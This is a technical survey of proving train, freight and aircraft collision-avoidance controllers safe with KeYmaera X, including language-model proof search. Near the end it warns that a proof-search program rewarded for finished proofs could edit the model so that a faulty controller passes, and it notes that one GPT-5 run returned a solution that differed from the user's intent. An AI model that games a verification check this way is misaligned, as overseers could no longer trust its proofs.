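```

SB is the distance from the end of the authority at which the automatic protection starts to brake. The loop can run the train and the centre in any order, so a radio message can arrive between any two cycles, whatever its delay.

This model is unsafe. It allows a train to start too fast for its authority, lets the centre issue any authority, and sets no lower limit on SB. Platzer and Quesel used the failed proofs to find the missing conditions. They began with a train that only brakes. Braking at b lowers v² by 2b per metre, so the train passes e with a squared speed of v² − 2b(e − x). The proof can succeed only if this is at most d², which gives the first constraint in the table. They took this constraint as the loop invariant, added the other parts of the controller one at a time, and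 looked for the condition under which each part preserves it.

| What lacked a limit | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Speed of the train | `v² − d² ≤ 2b(e − x)` |
| New authority (e₁, d₁) in place of (e, d) | `d² − d₁² ≤ 2b(e₁ − e)` |
| Braking point | `SB ≥ (v² − d²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·T²/2 + T·v)` |

With d = 0, the first and last rows are the stopping condition and the test χ for the stop line. Suppose a train at 80 m/s must slow to 40 m/s, with b = 0.5 m/s², A = 0.25 m/s² and T = 2 s. SB must then be at least 5,041 metres, of which 241 allow for the reaction time.

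The constraint on new authorities does not depend on the train's position or speed, because the centre may receive them late or not at all. If the old and new authorities both end in a full stop, the constraint reduces to e₁ ≥ e, so the centre may extend the authority but never shorten it. If the old authority let the train pass e at 40 m/s and the new one ends in a stop, the new end must be at least 1,600 metres beyond e. In an emergency, the centre sends a message that makes the train brake immediately.

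KeYmaera proved the corrected model safe in about four minutes without user input. Platzer and Quesel also proved that the constraints are as weak as possible. Any train that violates the speed or braking constraint can break its limit in the model, and any authority that violates the second row can let a train do so when radio messages get lost. A liveness proof shows that, under these constraints, the train can still reach every point on the track if the centre grants suitable authorities.

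Two further proofs bring the model closer to a real train. The first lets wind and friction change the acceleration by up to u at any moment, and shows that the constraints still work with b − u in place of b and A + u in place of A. In the example, u = 0.1 m/s² raises the braking distance from 4,800 to 6,000 metres. The second shows that wherever a standard speed regulator takes the train, the simple model, which allows any acceleration from −b to A, can be in the same place at the same time.

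The constraints were missing from the text of the specification, but a manufacturer who calculated the braking distance correctly would have met them anyway. The omission therefore does not mean that any real train braked too late.

### The forces on a freight train

US railways use software that predicts a freight train's stopping distance and applies the brakes if the driver has not slowed down in time. The Federal Railroad Administration (2013), which regulates rail safety, reported that this software was too conservative and could disrupt normal operations. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) presents new controllers based on the agency's model of train motion. In that model, the controllers never let a train pass the end of its authority, the point up to which it has permission to travel.

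Four effects make this harder than the European model:

- **Slope:** gravity adds or removes about 0.1 m/s² for each per cent of gradient, and the gradient changes along the track.
- **Curves:** they slow the train by an amount that also depends on its position.
- **Resistance:** it has one part that grows with the speed and another that grows with its square.
- **Air brakes:** the pressure change has to travel along the whole train, so the braking force builds up gradually to its maximum.

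Earlier proofs had left out at least two of these. Even without air brakes, the exact solution contains tangents, and quantifier elimination cannot handle them. Kabra and colleagues therefore gave the controller a polynomial that is never smaller than the true stopping distance. The simplest version assumes the steepest permitted downhill slope everywhere, which adds s to the acceleration, and ignores everything else, since curves, resistance and air brakes only slow the train:

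```
v·T + (A + s)·T²/2 + (v + (A + s)·T)²/(2(b − s))
```

Here b is the braking available immediately. This is the stop-line distance with A replaced by A + s and b by b − s, so the slope appears in the formula exactly as the disturbance did in the European proof. Differential invariants show that the real acceleration never exceeds the assumed one, so the real speed and the distance covered cannot exceed the assumed ones.

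This controller is safe but brakes much too early, and Kabra and colleagues improved it in three steps. First, they used the slope under the train. Track standards limit how much the gradient may change per metre, so the slope a few seconds from now cannot be much worse than the present one. How much worse depends on how far the train travels, and therefore on its speed, which itself depends on the slope. To avoid this circularity, they first computed a rough upper bound on the train's speed during the cycle, v + (A + s)·T, from the steepest slope, then used it to bound the change in slope. Repeating the calculation would tighten the bound further, with less gain each time. They handled curves the same way.

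In the second step, Kabra and colleagues accounted for the air brakes by calculating how far the train travels while the pressure builds up and how much farther it needs to stop. The formula changes if the train stops before the brakes reach full force, so they split the motion into three modes and proved the invariant in each.

Resistance was added last. The controller estimates the train's speed at the end of the cycle as if resistance stayed at its present value. This is safe only when the train can still accelerate, because resistance then grows during the cycle. The controller checks this condition and otherwise uses the formula without resistance. The proof compares the real train with an imaginary one that starts at the same speed and always has the worst slope and curve the bounds allow. Whenever their speeds are equal, the imaginary train accelerates at least as fast, so the real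 train is never faster.

The theorem leaves the slope and curve of the track as unknown functions with known bounds. The proof still holds when a railway substitutes its own track and train data. A language model has since found a KeYmaera X proof for a train controller with air brakes and speed-dependent resistance, as Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*.

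### How early the train brakes

Kabra and colleagues compared their controller with an existing braking algorithm in simulations of a loaded freight train of about 10,000 tonnes. The existing algorithm computes the stopping distance step by step, holding the forces constant within each step, and then adds a safety margin. On one track, the train ran at 97 km/h through a trough, where the grade changed from 0.5% downhill to 0.5% uphill. The other track had a crest, where the grade changed from 3% uphill to 3% downhill.

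| Controller | Trough | Crest |
|---|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with its margin | stops 616 m early | stops 469 m early |
| Existing algorithm without the margin | 3 m too far | 4 m too far |
| Verified controller | stops 101 m early | stops 161 m early |

The railway's target is to stop no more than 305 metres early. The existing algorithm needs its margin because its stepwise calculation can overestimate or underestimate the stopping distance. In the trough, it underestimated the distance for 19 of 400 end-point positions, and the table shows one of those 19. The comparison without the margin is therefore a deliberately difficult case for the existing algorithm.

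The theorem covers the trough test but not the crest test, because it assumes locomotives strong enough to hold the train on the steepest slope without air brakes, and those in the crest test were too weak. The verified controller stopped the simulated train in time there too, but the proof does not guarantee this. The simulated trains obeyed the same equations as the proof, so the tests show how cautious the controller is, but not whether the equations fit a real train.

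### Advice to climb or descend

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it. The developers built a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might climb, descend or turn, and used a computer to find the advice that best avoids near collisions without disturbing pilots too often. This produced a huge table of scores that the system looks up in flight.

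The table was not designed with proof in mind, and it is too large to prove safe directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team on an indirect proof, described in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each piece of advice, they derived a safe region, the set of situations in which following that advice prevents a near collision. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera and then checked whether the table gives each piece of advice only inside its region.

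A near collision means that the aircraft are within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. There are 16 pieces of advice, and each sets a lower or upper limit on the vertical speed. The model also assumes how quickly and how strongly the pilot responds:

| Advice | Vertical speed, ft/min | Latest response | Least acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | 0 or less | 5 s | g/4 |
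| Do not descend | 0 or more | 5 s | g/4 |
| Climb | 1,500 or more | 5 s | g/4 |
| Descend | −1,500 or less | 5 s | g/4 |
| Strengthened climb | 2,500 or more | 3 s | g/3 |

If the pilot responds immediately and the aircraft meet head-on, the model looks like this:

```
advice  =  keep the old advice  ∪  (choose w and f;  ?(safe region for w and f))
motion  =  a := *;  {r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  w·v ≥ w·f  ∨  w·a ≥ q}

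starting conditions  →  [(advice; motion)*] (|r| > 500 ft  ∨  |h| > 100 ft)
```

The other aircraft, called the intruder, is at horizontal distance r and height h relative to the aircraft that gets the advice, and c is the closing speed. The advice sets a limit f on the vertical speed v, a lower limit if w = 1 and an upper one if w = −1. The domain requires the aircraft either to respect the limit already or to be accelerating towards it at q or more. The model therefore excludes pilots who ignore the advice, so the theorem does not cover a pilot who follows conflicting advice from air traffic control instead. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control had given conflicting advice.

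To find the safe region for "climb", Jeannin and colleagues traced the lowest path that complies. The aircraft accelerates upwards at exactly q until its climb rate reaches f, then climbs steadily at f. Every other compliant path lies on or above this one, so the intruder is safe if it is more than 100 feet below the path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally. Checking this condition directly means considering every future moment. They needed a quicker test for the comparison with the table, so they worked out the region's boundary piece by piece, as parabolas and straight lines, and proved that the two descriptions match.

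The pilot's delay makes the danger much greater, because the model lets the aircraft accelerate in the wrong direction until the pilot responds. Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, and one pilot gets advice to climb. If the pilot responds immediately at g/4, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after 5.6 seconds. If the pilot first pushes down at g/3 for three seconds, the aircraft sinks 34 metres before it begins to climb and is 100 feet above the intruder only after 17 seconds. At a closing speed of 450 m/s, the advice is then safe only if the aircraft are at least 7.8 kilometres apart.

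Real encounters are rarely exactly head-on. Jeannin and colleagues reduced other encounters to the head-on case by considering only the vertical plane that contains the intruder's path relative to the other aircraft. This works because they assume that neither aircraft turns. They also assume that sensors are perfect and that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant.

### 648 billion situations

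Jeannin and colleagues examined run 13 of ACAS X, which has entries for 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, direction, speeds, height and previous advice. They compared the advice for each combination with the safe regions. Each check was a simple calculation because the proof already covered everything that could happen afterwards.

| | Pilot responds after 3 s | Pilot responds immediately |
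|---|---|---|
| Advice safe, or no safe advice exists | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| Unsafe advice although safe advice exists | 2.3% (15.2 billion) | 2.4% (15.6 billion) |

The first row includes both good advice and hopeless situations, so it does not mean that the table is safe 97.7% of the time. The entries are not equally likely to occur, so 2.3% is not the risk in flight either.

In one of the unsafe entries, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither changed its flight path, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds and be more than 700 feet apart vertically by the time they came within 500 feet horizontally. The table's advice is "do not climb", so the first aircraft levels off, the intruder comes down to its height, and they nearly collide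 after about 20 seconds. The developers traced the error mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally, and began to improve the estimate.

Other entries failed because the table gave no advice. ACAS X can issue new advice every second, so Jeannin and colleagues counted giving no advice as safe if some advice would still be safe one second later. In one entry, the intruder was 17,500 feet away and about seven seconds from meeting an aircraft that was climbing at 10,000 feet per minute. After one second without advice and the pilot's three-second delay, even an order to descend came too late.

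The comparison covered only the table entries. ACAS X interpolates between entries, so the advice with the best score in the middle of a cell may not have the best score at any of its corners. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

### Faults and false alarms

When a design disagrees with a proved region, the design may be faulty or the region may be narrower than it needs to be. The train model's constraints are exact, so every violation has a counterexample in the model. A violation of the aircraft regions does not guarantee a counterexample, because those regions assume that the pilot follows one piece of advice forever.

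But ACAS X often begins with silence or mild advice, to avoid disturbing pilots, and corrects it later if necessary. Its designers therefore regarded many of the reported cases as false alarms. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) wrote in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* that "Anything is safe if you are far enough away". They introduced a weaker requirement, that the advice is either safe or can still be made safe by later advice.

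This requirement needs upper as well as lower limits on the aircraft's motion. If later advice may reverse a climb, the proof must account for how high the aircraft could be by then and how fast it could be climbing. The extended model therefore caps upward acceleration, typically at g/2, and climb rate, typically at 10,000 feet per minute. Advice can meet the new requirement only if the system actually issues the follow-up advice, so the guarantee now depends on a sequence of table entries.

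The regions contain no details of the table, so the developers can reuse them for each new version. Jeannin and colleagues also discussed with the developers three ways to build the regions into ACAS X. The optimisation could penalise unsafe advice, the scores could be adjusted in flight, or a final check could replace unsafe advice with safe advice. The final check gives the strongest guarantee but adds another component.

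### An intruder that acts

An intruder may also turn, climb or carry its own collision avoidance system. A box formula can include the intruder's manoeuvres, but it then covers all choices by both aircraft and cannot express that one pilot picks a good response to the other. A diamond formula is too weak, because it holds even if the aircraft avoid a collision only when the intruder cooperates.

Differential game logic, an extension of dL, assigns each choice to one of two players. A formula can then state that one player has a winning strategy, meaning a way to reach its goal whatever the other does. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) modelled the two aircraft in an encounter as independent players and proved conditions under which the aircraft with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision.

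Such a theorem still needs limits on the intruder. An intruder that matches every climb and descent stays at the same height, so vertical advice cannot separate the aircraft. A winning strategy shows only that a good manoeuvre exists. Checking whether the table recommends it requires another comparison like the one for run 13.

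## How proofs are found and checked

A bug in the prover could make a false claim about a vehicle look proved, even if the vehicle model were perfect. KeYmaera X limits this risk by separating the search for a proof from its checking. Users, search programs and language models may all propose steps, but only a small part of the prover, the kernel, can turn a formula into a theorem. The kernel accepts only steps that the logic's rules allow, so a faulty search program can waste time or miss a proof, but it cannot create a false theorem.

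### The kernel

Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017), in *Formally verified differential dynamic logic*, put the size of the kernel at about 1,700 lines of code. It can be this short because it stores each axiom of dL as a finished formula with placeholders, and a single rule, uniform substitution, fills the placeholders in. The axiom for assignments, for example, is

```
[x := f] p(x)  ↔  p(f)
```

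where f stands for any value and p for any property. Careless substitution can produce nonsense. If 1 replaces f and the fixed statement "x = 1" replaces p, the result is

```
[x := 1] x = 1  ↔  x = 1
```

The left-hand side is always true, but the right-hand side is true only if x is already 1. The rule does not allow this replacement because the replacement contains x, which the program changes. Many provers attach conditions of this kind to each axiom separately, and each condition is a possible source of error. The kernel of KeYmaera X has them in one place.

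Platzer had proved on paper that the axioms and the substitution rule never lead to a false theorem. Bohrer and colleagues repeated the proof in two general-purpose proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq), so an error in the argument would now go undetected only if both failed to catch it. The work exposed a subtle soundness bug in the KeYmaera X code that renames variables. A soundness bug can let the prover accept a false formula. The developers fixed it.

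The formalisation covers the logic but only some of the additional rules that KeYmaera X uses for speed. It does not cover KeYmaera X's program code, which people wrote to match the logic. It also cannot show that the definitions are right, for example that the formal meaning of a differential equation matches what an engineer has in mind.

A further safeguard is to store the proof so that somebody else can check it with another program. *Proving autonomous vehicle and advanced driver assistance systems safety* (2016), a US transport research report, describes an extension of dL in which proofs are expressions of the logic and serve as safety certificates. A regulator could check such a certificate without trusting the software that found the proof or the company that ran it.

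### Arithmetic from outside

Once the rules have removed the program from a formula, KeYmaera X sends the remaining arithmetic to an outside solver, either Z3 or Mathematica, instead of handling it in the kernel, and accepts the answer without checking it. If the solver wrongly reported that a formula was true, that error would become part of the proof. Anyone who relies on a KeYmaera X theorem therefore trusts the solver too, and Mathematica is a commercial product whose source code outsiders cannot inspect.

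Solvers can decide such formulas by quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula without "for all" and "there is". Take the statement that a car's speed stays within the limit V during a control cycle:

```
for every s from 0 to T:  v + A·s ≤ V        becomes        v + A·T ≤ V
```

with A and T positive. Alfred Tarski showed that this is possible for every formula built from real numbers, addition, multiplication and comparisons. The trouble is the time it takes. In the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so each further variable can square the work. A thousand steps become a million, and with one more variable a million million.

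Symbolic parameters make the arithmetic harder, since every letter counts as a variable. The arithmetic for the accelerating car in the stop-line proof contains x, m, v, A, b, T and s. But x and m occur only in the combination m − x, so the user can replace it with a single variable d and prove the formula for every d. Users also drop assumptions that a goal does not need. Both steps are sound, because a formula proved for all d, or from fewer assumptions, also holds in the original case. If the user drops a needed assumption, the goal becomes false and the solver cannot prove it.

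### What the highway proofs cost

A user writes a KeYmaera X proof as a script of commands called tactics, and each tactic can trigger thousands of steps in the kernel. Prebet and colleagues published the size and running time of each proof for their highway model.

| Proof | Script size | Kernel steps | Time | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind: the invariant survives the motion | 48 | 15,378 | 21.4 s | 10.6 s |
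| Ahead: the invariant survives the motion | 97 | 17,456 | 14.5 s | 9.9 s |
| Behind: no collision | 84 | 21,068 | 14.7 s | 8.2 s |
| Ahead: no collision | 110 | 25,689 | 16.4 s | 6.9 s |
| A controller with a neural network's outputs refines the original | 143 | 2,446 | 4.1 s | 1.9 s |
| The whole model with this controller refines the original | 88 | 3,716 | 2.9 s | 0 s |
| Behind, with this controller: no collision | 8 | 24,942 | 1.2 s | 0 s |
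| A shorter test for neural networks is equivalent to the full one | 326 | 11,902 | 104.6 s | 70.5 s |

All eight proofs together run in three minutes, and arithmetic takes 60% of that time. The proof in the last row has the longest script and takes most of the time, although it involves no car motion. It is long because it compares two tests that must agree in every case, and both tests have many cases.

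The step counts include the steps in any lemmas a proof uses. The theorem in the seventh row needs a script of size only 8 because it combines the collision proof (21,068 steps) with the refinement proof (3,716 steps) and adds 158 steps of its own. Refinement thus lets the new controller inherit its safety with little extra proof.

The times are for running finished scripts. They leave out the time that people needed to write them, which is usually far longer.

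### What completeness promises

A logic is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. dL is sound, but no set of rules can make it complete. A loop that starts at zero and keeps adding one reaches exactly the whole numbers, so dL formulas can state problems about whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can solve all of these problems.

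The older completeness theorems for dL are therefore relative. They show that dL could prove every true formula if it had an oracle that answered every question about differential equations alone. A similar theorem uses an oracle for discrete programs alone. No computer program can be either oracle. The theorems are still useful to prover designers because they show that the rules for loops, choices and sequences are sufficient and that combining software with motion creates no difficulty of its own.

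Some narrower results need no oracle. If a condition is an invariant of a differential equation built from polynomials, dL can prove that it is. So once someone verifying a car has written down the right invariant, a proof about the motion exists. The arithmetic may still take too long, and the theorem does not provide a way to find the invariant.

In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) added a result for whole hybrid systems, with loops and unlimited time. They proved that every true diamond formula, meaning a claim that a system can reach some state, has a proof if the formula is robust. Robustness requires the tests in the program and the goal to use strict inequalities such as x > 0. A strict inequality that is true stays true if the values change very slightly, whereas −x² ≥ x² is true only when x is exactly zero. The theorem's proof also shows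 how a computer could find a proof of each true robust formula.

A crash is also a state that a model can reach, so if a faulty controller in such a model can cause a crash, and the crash would still happen if the values changed slightly, there is a proof that the controller can cause it. There is no matching guarantee for safety. When KeYmaera X fails to prove that a car never crashes, the claim may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the prover.

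### Other provers, and checking numerical results

Several other provers handle hybrid systems. HHL Prover and HHLPy use scripts in which the user states the invariants of loops and differential equations. IsaVODEs verifies hybrid systems inside Isabelle, and Plaidypvs embeds dL in PVS, another general-purpose prover. Both can use the mathematics already formalised in those systems. KeYmaera X has stronger automation and, by its developers' account, has done better with it in the yearly competition than other provers did with hand-written scripts.

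The numerical reachability tools compute quickly, but they are large programs that work with rounded numbers. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, let such a tool compute the answer and then check that answer as a dL proof. A small example from their paper shows how. A quantity x grows at the rate x², starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25, and runs for an eighth of a time unit. The tool proposes an approximation with an error bound:

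```
x  =  z + z²·t,   with an error of at most 1/8
```

To check this, the proof temporarily assumes that the error bound holds and uses it to work out how fast x can grow. Under that assumption, the error lies between −0.047 and 0.082. To break the bound, the error would first have to reach 0.125. Until then the assumption holds and the error cannot exceed 0.082, so it never reaches 0.125. dL has a rule for this kind of argument. Qian and Platzer proved that every approximation that passes the check with some margin has a dL proof, and that a program can generate it.

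Qian and Platzer extracted 17 results from three tools on benchmark problems from ARCH-COMP and checked them with a program written in the proof assistant Lean. The program certified all eight results from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejection shows only that the recorded error bounds fail the check, and the computed sets may still be correct. However, the faults behind the rejections led Qian and Platzer to other problems on which Flow* and JuliaReach did compute wrong sets.

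KeYmaera X can check the same proofs, but very slowly. On one problem it took 459 seconds to check the first 10 of 10,001 time steps, and at that rate the whole proof would take about five days. The Lean program checked all 10,001 steps in 103 seconds. Because the Lean program is compiled, its users also have to trust Lean's compiler. None of the benchmark problems involves a vehicle, and each result covers a fixed length of time.

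### The part left to people

For loops and steering, somebody has to find the invariants. KeYmaera X includes a generator that proposes differential invariants, but a good loop invariant usually contains the idea of the whole design, as the stopping condition does for the car at the stop line. For that proof, a script would look roughly like this:

```
loop("v^2 <= 2*b*(m-x) & v >= 0", 1); <(
    QE,      /* true at the start  */
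    auto,    /* survives one round */
    QE       /* implies safety     */
)
```

In simpler proofs, the user supplies one formula, and `auto` and `QE` (quantifier elimination) complete the proof. In harder proofs, `auto` gets stuck, and the user has to choose the rule for each differential equation, find a workable order for the differential cuts and split the arithmetic into pieces.

A script can also stop working when the prover is updated. If `auto` tries steps in a different order in the new version, it may fail to close a goal that it used to close. The theorem is still true, but someone has to repair the script. Scripts that spell out the steps are longer but less likely to break in this way.

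Designers usually begin with a simple model and add features, and each addition needs a new proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) reduces this work with refinement. If the new part of a program can do only what the old part could, then the whole new program can do only what the old program could, so the old safety theorem still holds. The user only has to prove that the new part refines the old one. If the change is safe only because of where it occurs, for example because an earlier test has ruled out some states, the proof can use that fact.

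Their paper also includes a warning about editing models by hand. Suppose an engineer adds `?y = 0; y := 1` to the control loop, where y is a new variable that nothing else uses. The first round sets y to 1, so the test fails in every later round. The model then describes only trips of a single control cycle, and a safety theorem about it does not apply to longer trips. Adding only `y := 1` would be harmless.

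### Filling in the conditions automatically

Engineers can usually write down the physics and list the possible actions. The hard part is the condition under which each action is safe. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, present a method that finds these conditions. The user supplies a model with gaps, here for a train that must stay before a point e:

```
A > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ (gap 1)
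   →  [( ((?(gap 2); a := A) ∪ (?(gap 3); a := −b));  plant )*] x < e
```

CESAR starts with the first gap, the set of states from which the train can stay safe forever. It defines this set using a game between the controller and an opponent. The controller chooses to accelerate or brake in each cycle, and the opponent chooses how long each cycle lasts, up to T, and how many cycles there are. The set consists of the states from which the controller can always win. This is the best possible answer, but it contains a loop, and a train's computer needs a plain inequality.

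CESAR therefore makes the game harder for the controller's player, who may now only brake. Braking in many short cycles is the same as braking once for as long as the opponent likes, so the loop disappears and the rest is a short calculation. Any state from which the player wins this harder game is also a winning state of the original game, so the resulting condition is safe:

```
gap 1:   e − x  >  v²/(2b)
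```

For the second gap, CESAR asks when one cycle of acceleration preserves gap 1:

```
gap 2:   e − x  >  v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2b)
```

The third gap becomes "true" because braking is always allowed. Apart from the strict inequality, these are the stop-line conditions that took several pages of algebra to derive by hand.

Allowing only one action does not make the first condition too narrow for this train, because if full braking cannot keep the train safe from a given state, no other choice can. In other systems the controller may have to switch actions to stay safe. CESAR can allow up to a chosen number of switches, but the calculations then take longer. A second game, with the roles reversed, can show that the condition is still as wide as possible. CESAR also requires at least one action to be available in every state that the first condition allows. Without this requirement,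 it could satisfy the safety formula by forbidding every action, leaving the controller with no permitted move.

### Proofs by a language model

CESAR still needs a model simple enough for its calculations. In March 2026, Kabra and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 on five systems that KeYmaera X's automation could not prove, giving it the same general instructions for each.

The program first asks GPT-5 to analyse the formula and say who controls which choice and what kinds of behaviour the system has. Then it repeats a cycle:

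1. GPT-5 writes a tactic script. It sees the formula, a guide to the tactic language and a summary of earlier attempts.
2. KeYmaera X runs the script. If the proof is complete, the program stops. Otherwise KeYmaera X reports where the proof failed.
3. GPT-5 updates the summary with the new result, what it has learned so far and what to try next.

Kabra and colleagues allowed two rounds of four parallel attempts per system. Each round ended when one attempt succeeded or the round had cost $12. In a second experiment, GPT-5 also had to find the control conditions, with a limit of $10.

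| System | Requirement | Cost of proof, both rounds | Cost of finding the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with air brakes and resistance | stops before the end of its authority | $12.2 | $5.5 |
| Nuclear plant cooling | absorbs enough heat in time with limited coolant | $12.7 | $10.0, unsolved |
| Predators and prey | both populations stay above a minimum | $15.6 | $2.8 |
| Chemical reaction | temperature stays below a limit | $5.7 | $0.7 |
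| Coupled oscillators | sum of the two positions stays below a limit | $8.8 | $0.7 |

GPT-5 proved all five. Nine of the ten rounds succeeded, which suggests that the results did not depend on one lucky attempt. By the paper's anecdotal account, a human expert took three days to find the cooling proof, while GPT-5 found one in 47 minutes in the first round.

The summary was essential. When Kabra and colleagues replaced it with a full list of earlier scripts and their outcomes, GPT-5 proved only the chemical reaction and the oscillators. The full list contains more information, but most of it is long error reports that help little. The analysis at the start mattered much less.

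The search for conditions works backwards from the end of the program, as in the RSS method for driving goals. The software calculates the easy parts, and GPT-5 guesses the condition at loops, motions and choices. The solver or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 decides whether the guess is right but needs a better proof, or whether an earlier guess was wrong and the search must return to it. Without these two ways to recover, the software solved two systems instead of four.

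The scripts are ordinary KeYmaera X scripts that people can read. The 49-line script for predators and prey includes a trivial step, the claim that 1 = 1, which GPT-5 inserted to get around a bug that blocked a legitimate rule. That bug could only prevent proofs, unlike the renaming bug of 2017.

Five systems are a small sample, and only the train is a vehicle. Its starting condition already requires a gap greater than v²/(2b), and constant braking is enough from there because resistance and air brakes only slow the train further. The proof therefore uses the same central idea as the stop-line example, and the hard part is applying it through the nested loops and the changing brake force. The experiment shows that a language model can do much of the proving. Because experts had written all five formulas beforehand, it gives little evidence about whether a language model can write a good model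 of a vehicle.

### Where the work goes when proofs are cheap

The kernel makes language models unusually suitable for this task. In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues more generally that a model's invented nonsense does no harm in a proof script, because the checker rejects it and the model must try again. He expects this to change the economics of verification.

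The change has already begun for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that its model Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points and show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs up to 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions, with 33 lines of proof for each. No team of people would write proofs this long, and nobody needs to read them because a program checks them.

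It helped greatly that most of the specification for these proofs already existed. Programmers had written fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes, and Claude had to show that no input of the permitted size makes such a test crash. The proofs also needed a model of the processor and the operating system, both of which engineers had designed and documented.

A vehicle's plant model is a set of assumptions about brakes, tyres and other drivers, and no source code contains the right value of b. Someone also has to choose the property to prove, which may be as trivial as the one in the KeYmaera X sample file. In one experiment with GPT-5, Kabra and colleagues left out the step that plans the control strategy. The program still produced verified conditions for three systems, but one of them was a different solution from the one the user had described. The checker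 accepted it because it was safe.

The faulty stop-line test that Selvaraj and colleagues studied became provable when the model allowed only cycles of exactly T seconds. A search program that can edit the model and is rewarded for finished proofs could make the same change. People should therefore choose the model before the search starts and compare it with the model in the final theorem.

When proofs take little effort, people can also test a model by proving more than the one safety theorem. For the car at the stop line, it is also useful to prove that a car standing 100 metres before the line can get within 50 metres of it. This is true and easy to prove with the correct test and realistic values. If the test contains the typing error x − m, the claim is false, so the proof attempt would fail and reveal the mistake.

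## What the proofs assume, and how assumptions can mislead

KeYmaera X checks every step of a proof, but it takes the model as the user wrote it. Most of the vehicle models described so far share a small set of assumptions:

| Assumption | Where it stands in the formula | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes always deliver at least b | starting conditions, braking command | ice, overheated brakes |
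| The controller runs at least every T seconds | `t ≤ T` in the domain | software that hangs |
| Others brake at B at most, accelerate at A at most and keep to a speed limit | tests in the other driver's program | a car ahead that hits a lorry, a speeding car behind |
| Nobody drives backwards | `v ≥ 0` in the domain | a car that rolls back on a hill |
| Nobody cuts in too close | tests on new positions | a car that squeezes into a short gap |
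| The vehicle is a point that takes up each commanded acceleration at once | differential equations | brake pressure that builds up slowly, skidding |
| The controller knows all positions and speeds exactly | control tests | sensor noise, a pedestrian whom the sensors miss |
| A stopped vehicle is safe | safety property | a stop on a level crossing, a crash from behind |

A designer who is unsure of a value should choose a cautious one, which is low for b and high for T, A, B and the speed limit.

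Some of these assumptions are unavoidable. If an obstacle may appear one metre in front of a moving car, no controller is safe, so every model has to exclude that case somehow. Other assumptions, such as exact sensors, only simplify the proof, and a more detailed model can drop them.

Some assumptions are hard to see. Selvaraj and colleagues look for them in three places: the limits on the parameters, the tests on the components around the controller, and the domain of the differential equation. But they acknowledge another assumption that appears in none of these. Their plant contains `v′ = a`, where a is the acceleration the controller requested, so the car in the model follows every request perfectly. Ishii points out a similar assumption in his model of the Autoware controller, where the control signal stays constant during each stretch of motion.

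The model also implicitly assumes exact sensing. The control test and the plant use the same variable x, so the model cannot describe a sensor that reads the wrong position.

A larger T can cover some of this. Mitsch and colleagues include sensor and actuator delays in their robot's reaction time. If the brakes of the car at the stop line (30 m/s, A = 2, b = 8) need 0.3 seconds to respond, T grows from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and the gap the car needs grows from 75 to 87 metres.

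### Errors with a known limit

Wrong measurements need a change to the model itself. In one variant of their ground robot, Mitsch and colleagues add a measured position z next to the true position x:

```
measure  =  z := *;  ?(distance between z and x ≤ δ)
model    =  (measure; control; plant)*
```

The control test uses z, but the robot moves from x. Since z may be any point within δ of x, the proof must cover every error up to δ. The robot then needs exactly δ more distance than before.

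To allow for errors in measured speed, the controller adds the largest possible error to its reading and uses the sum in every formula. The model represents weak brakes and engines with a disturbance factor, as the stop-sign model does. Here the factor lies between some minimum D and 1 and may change at each decision. In the worst case, the robot accelerates on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground, so the distance formula replaces b with b·D but leaves A unchanged.

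The table applies these formulas to the robot and the car from earlier sections. The robot drives at 2 m/s among people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s (A = 1, b = 2, T = 0.1). For the car at the stop line, the obstacle speed is zero.

| Allowance for error | Robot among people | Car before a stop line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 m | 75.3 m |
| Position wrong by up to 0.5 m | 3.5 m | 75.8 m |
| Speed wrong by up to 0.2 m/s | 3.4 m | 76.2 m |
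| Brakes deliver at least 80% | 3.7 m | 90.3 m |
| Brakes deliver at least 50% | 5.7 m | 135.4 m |

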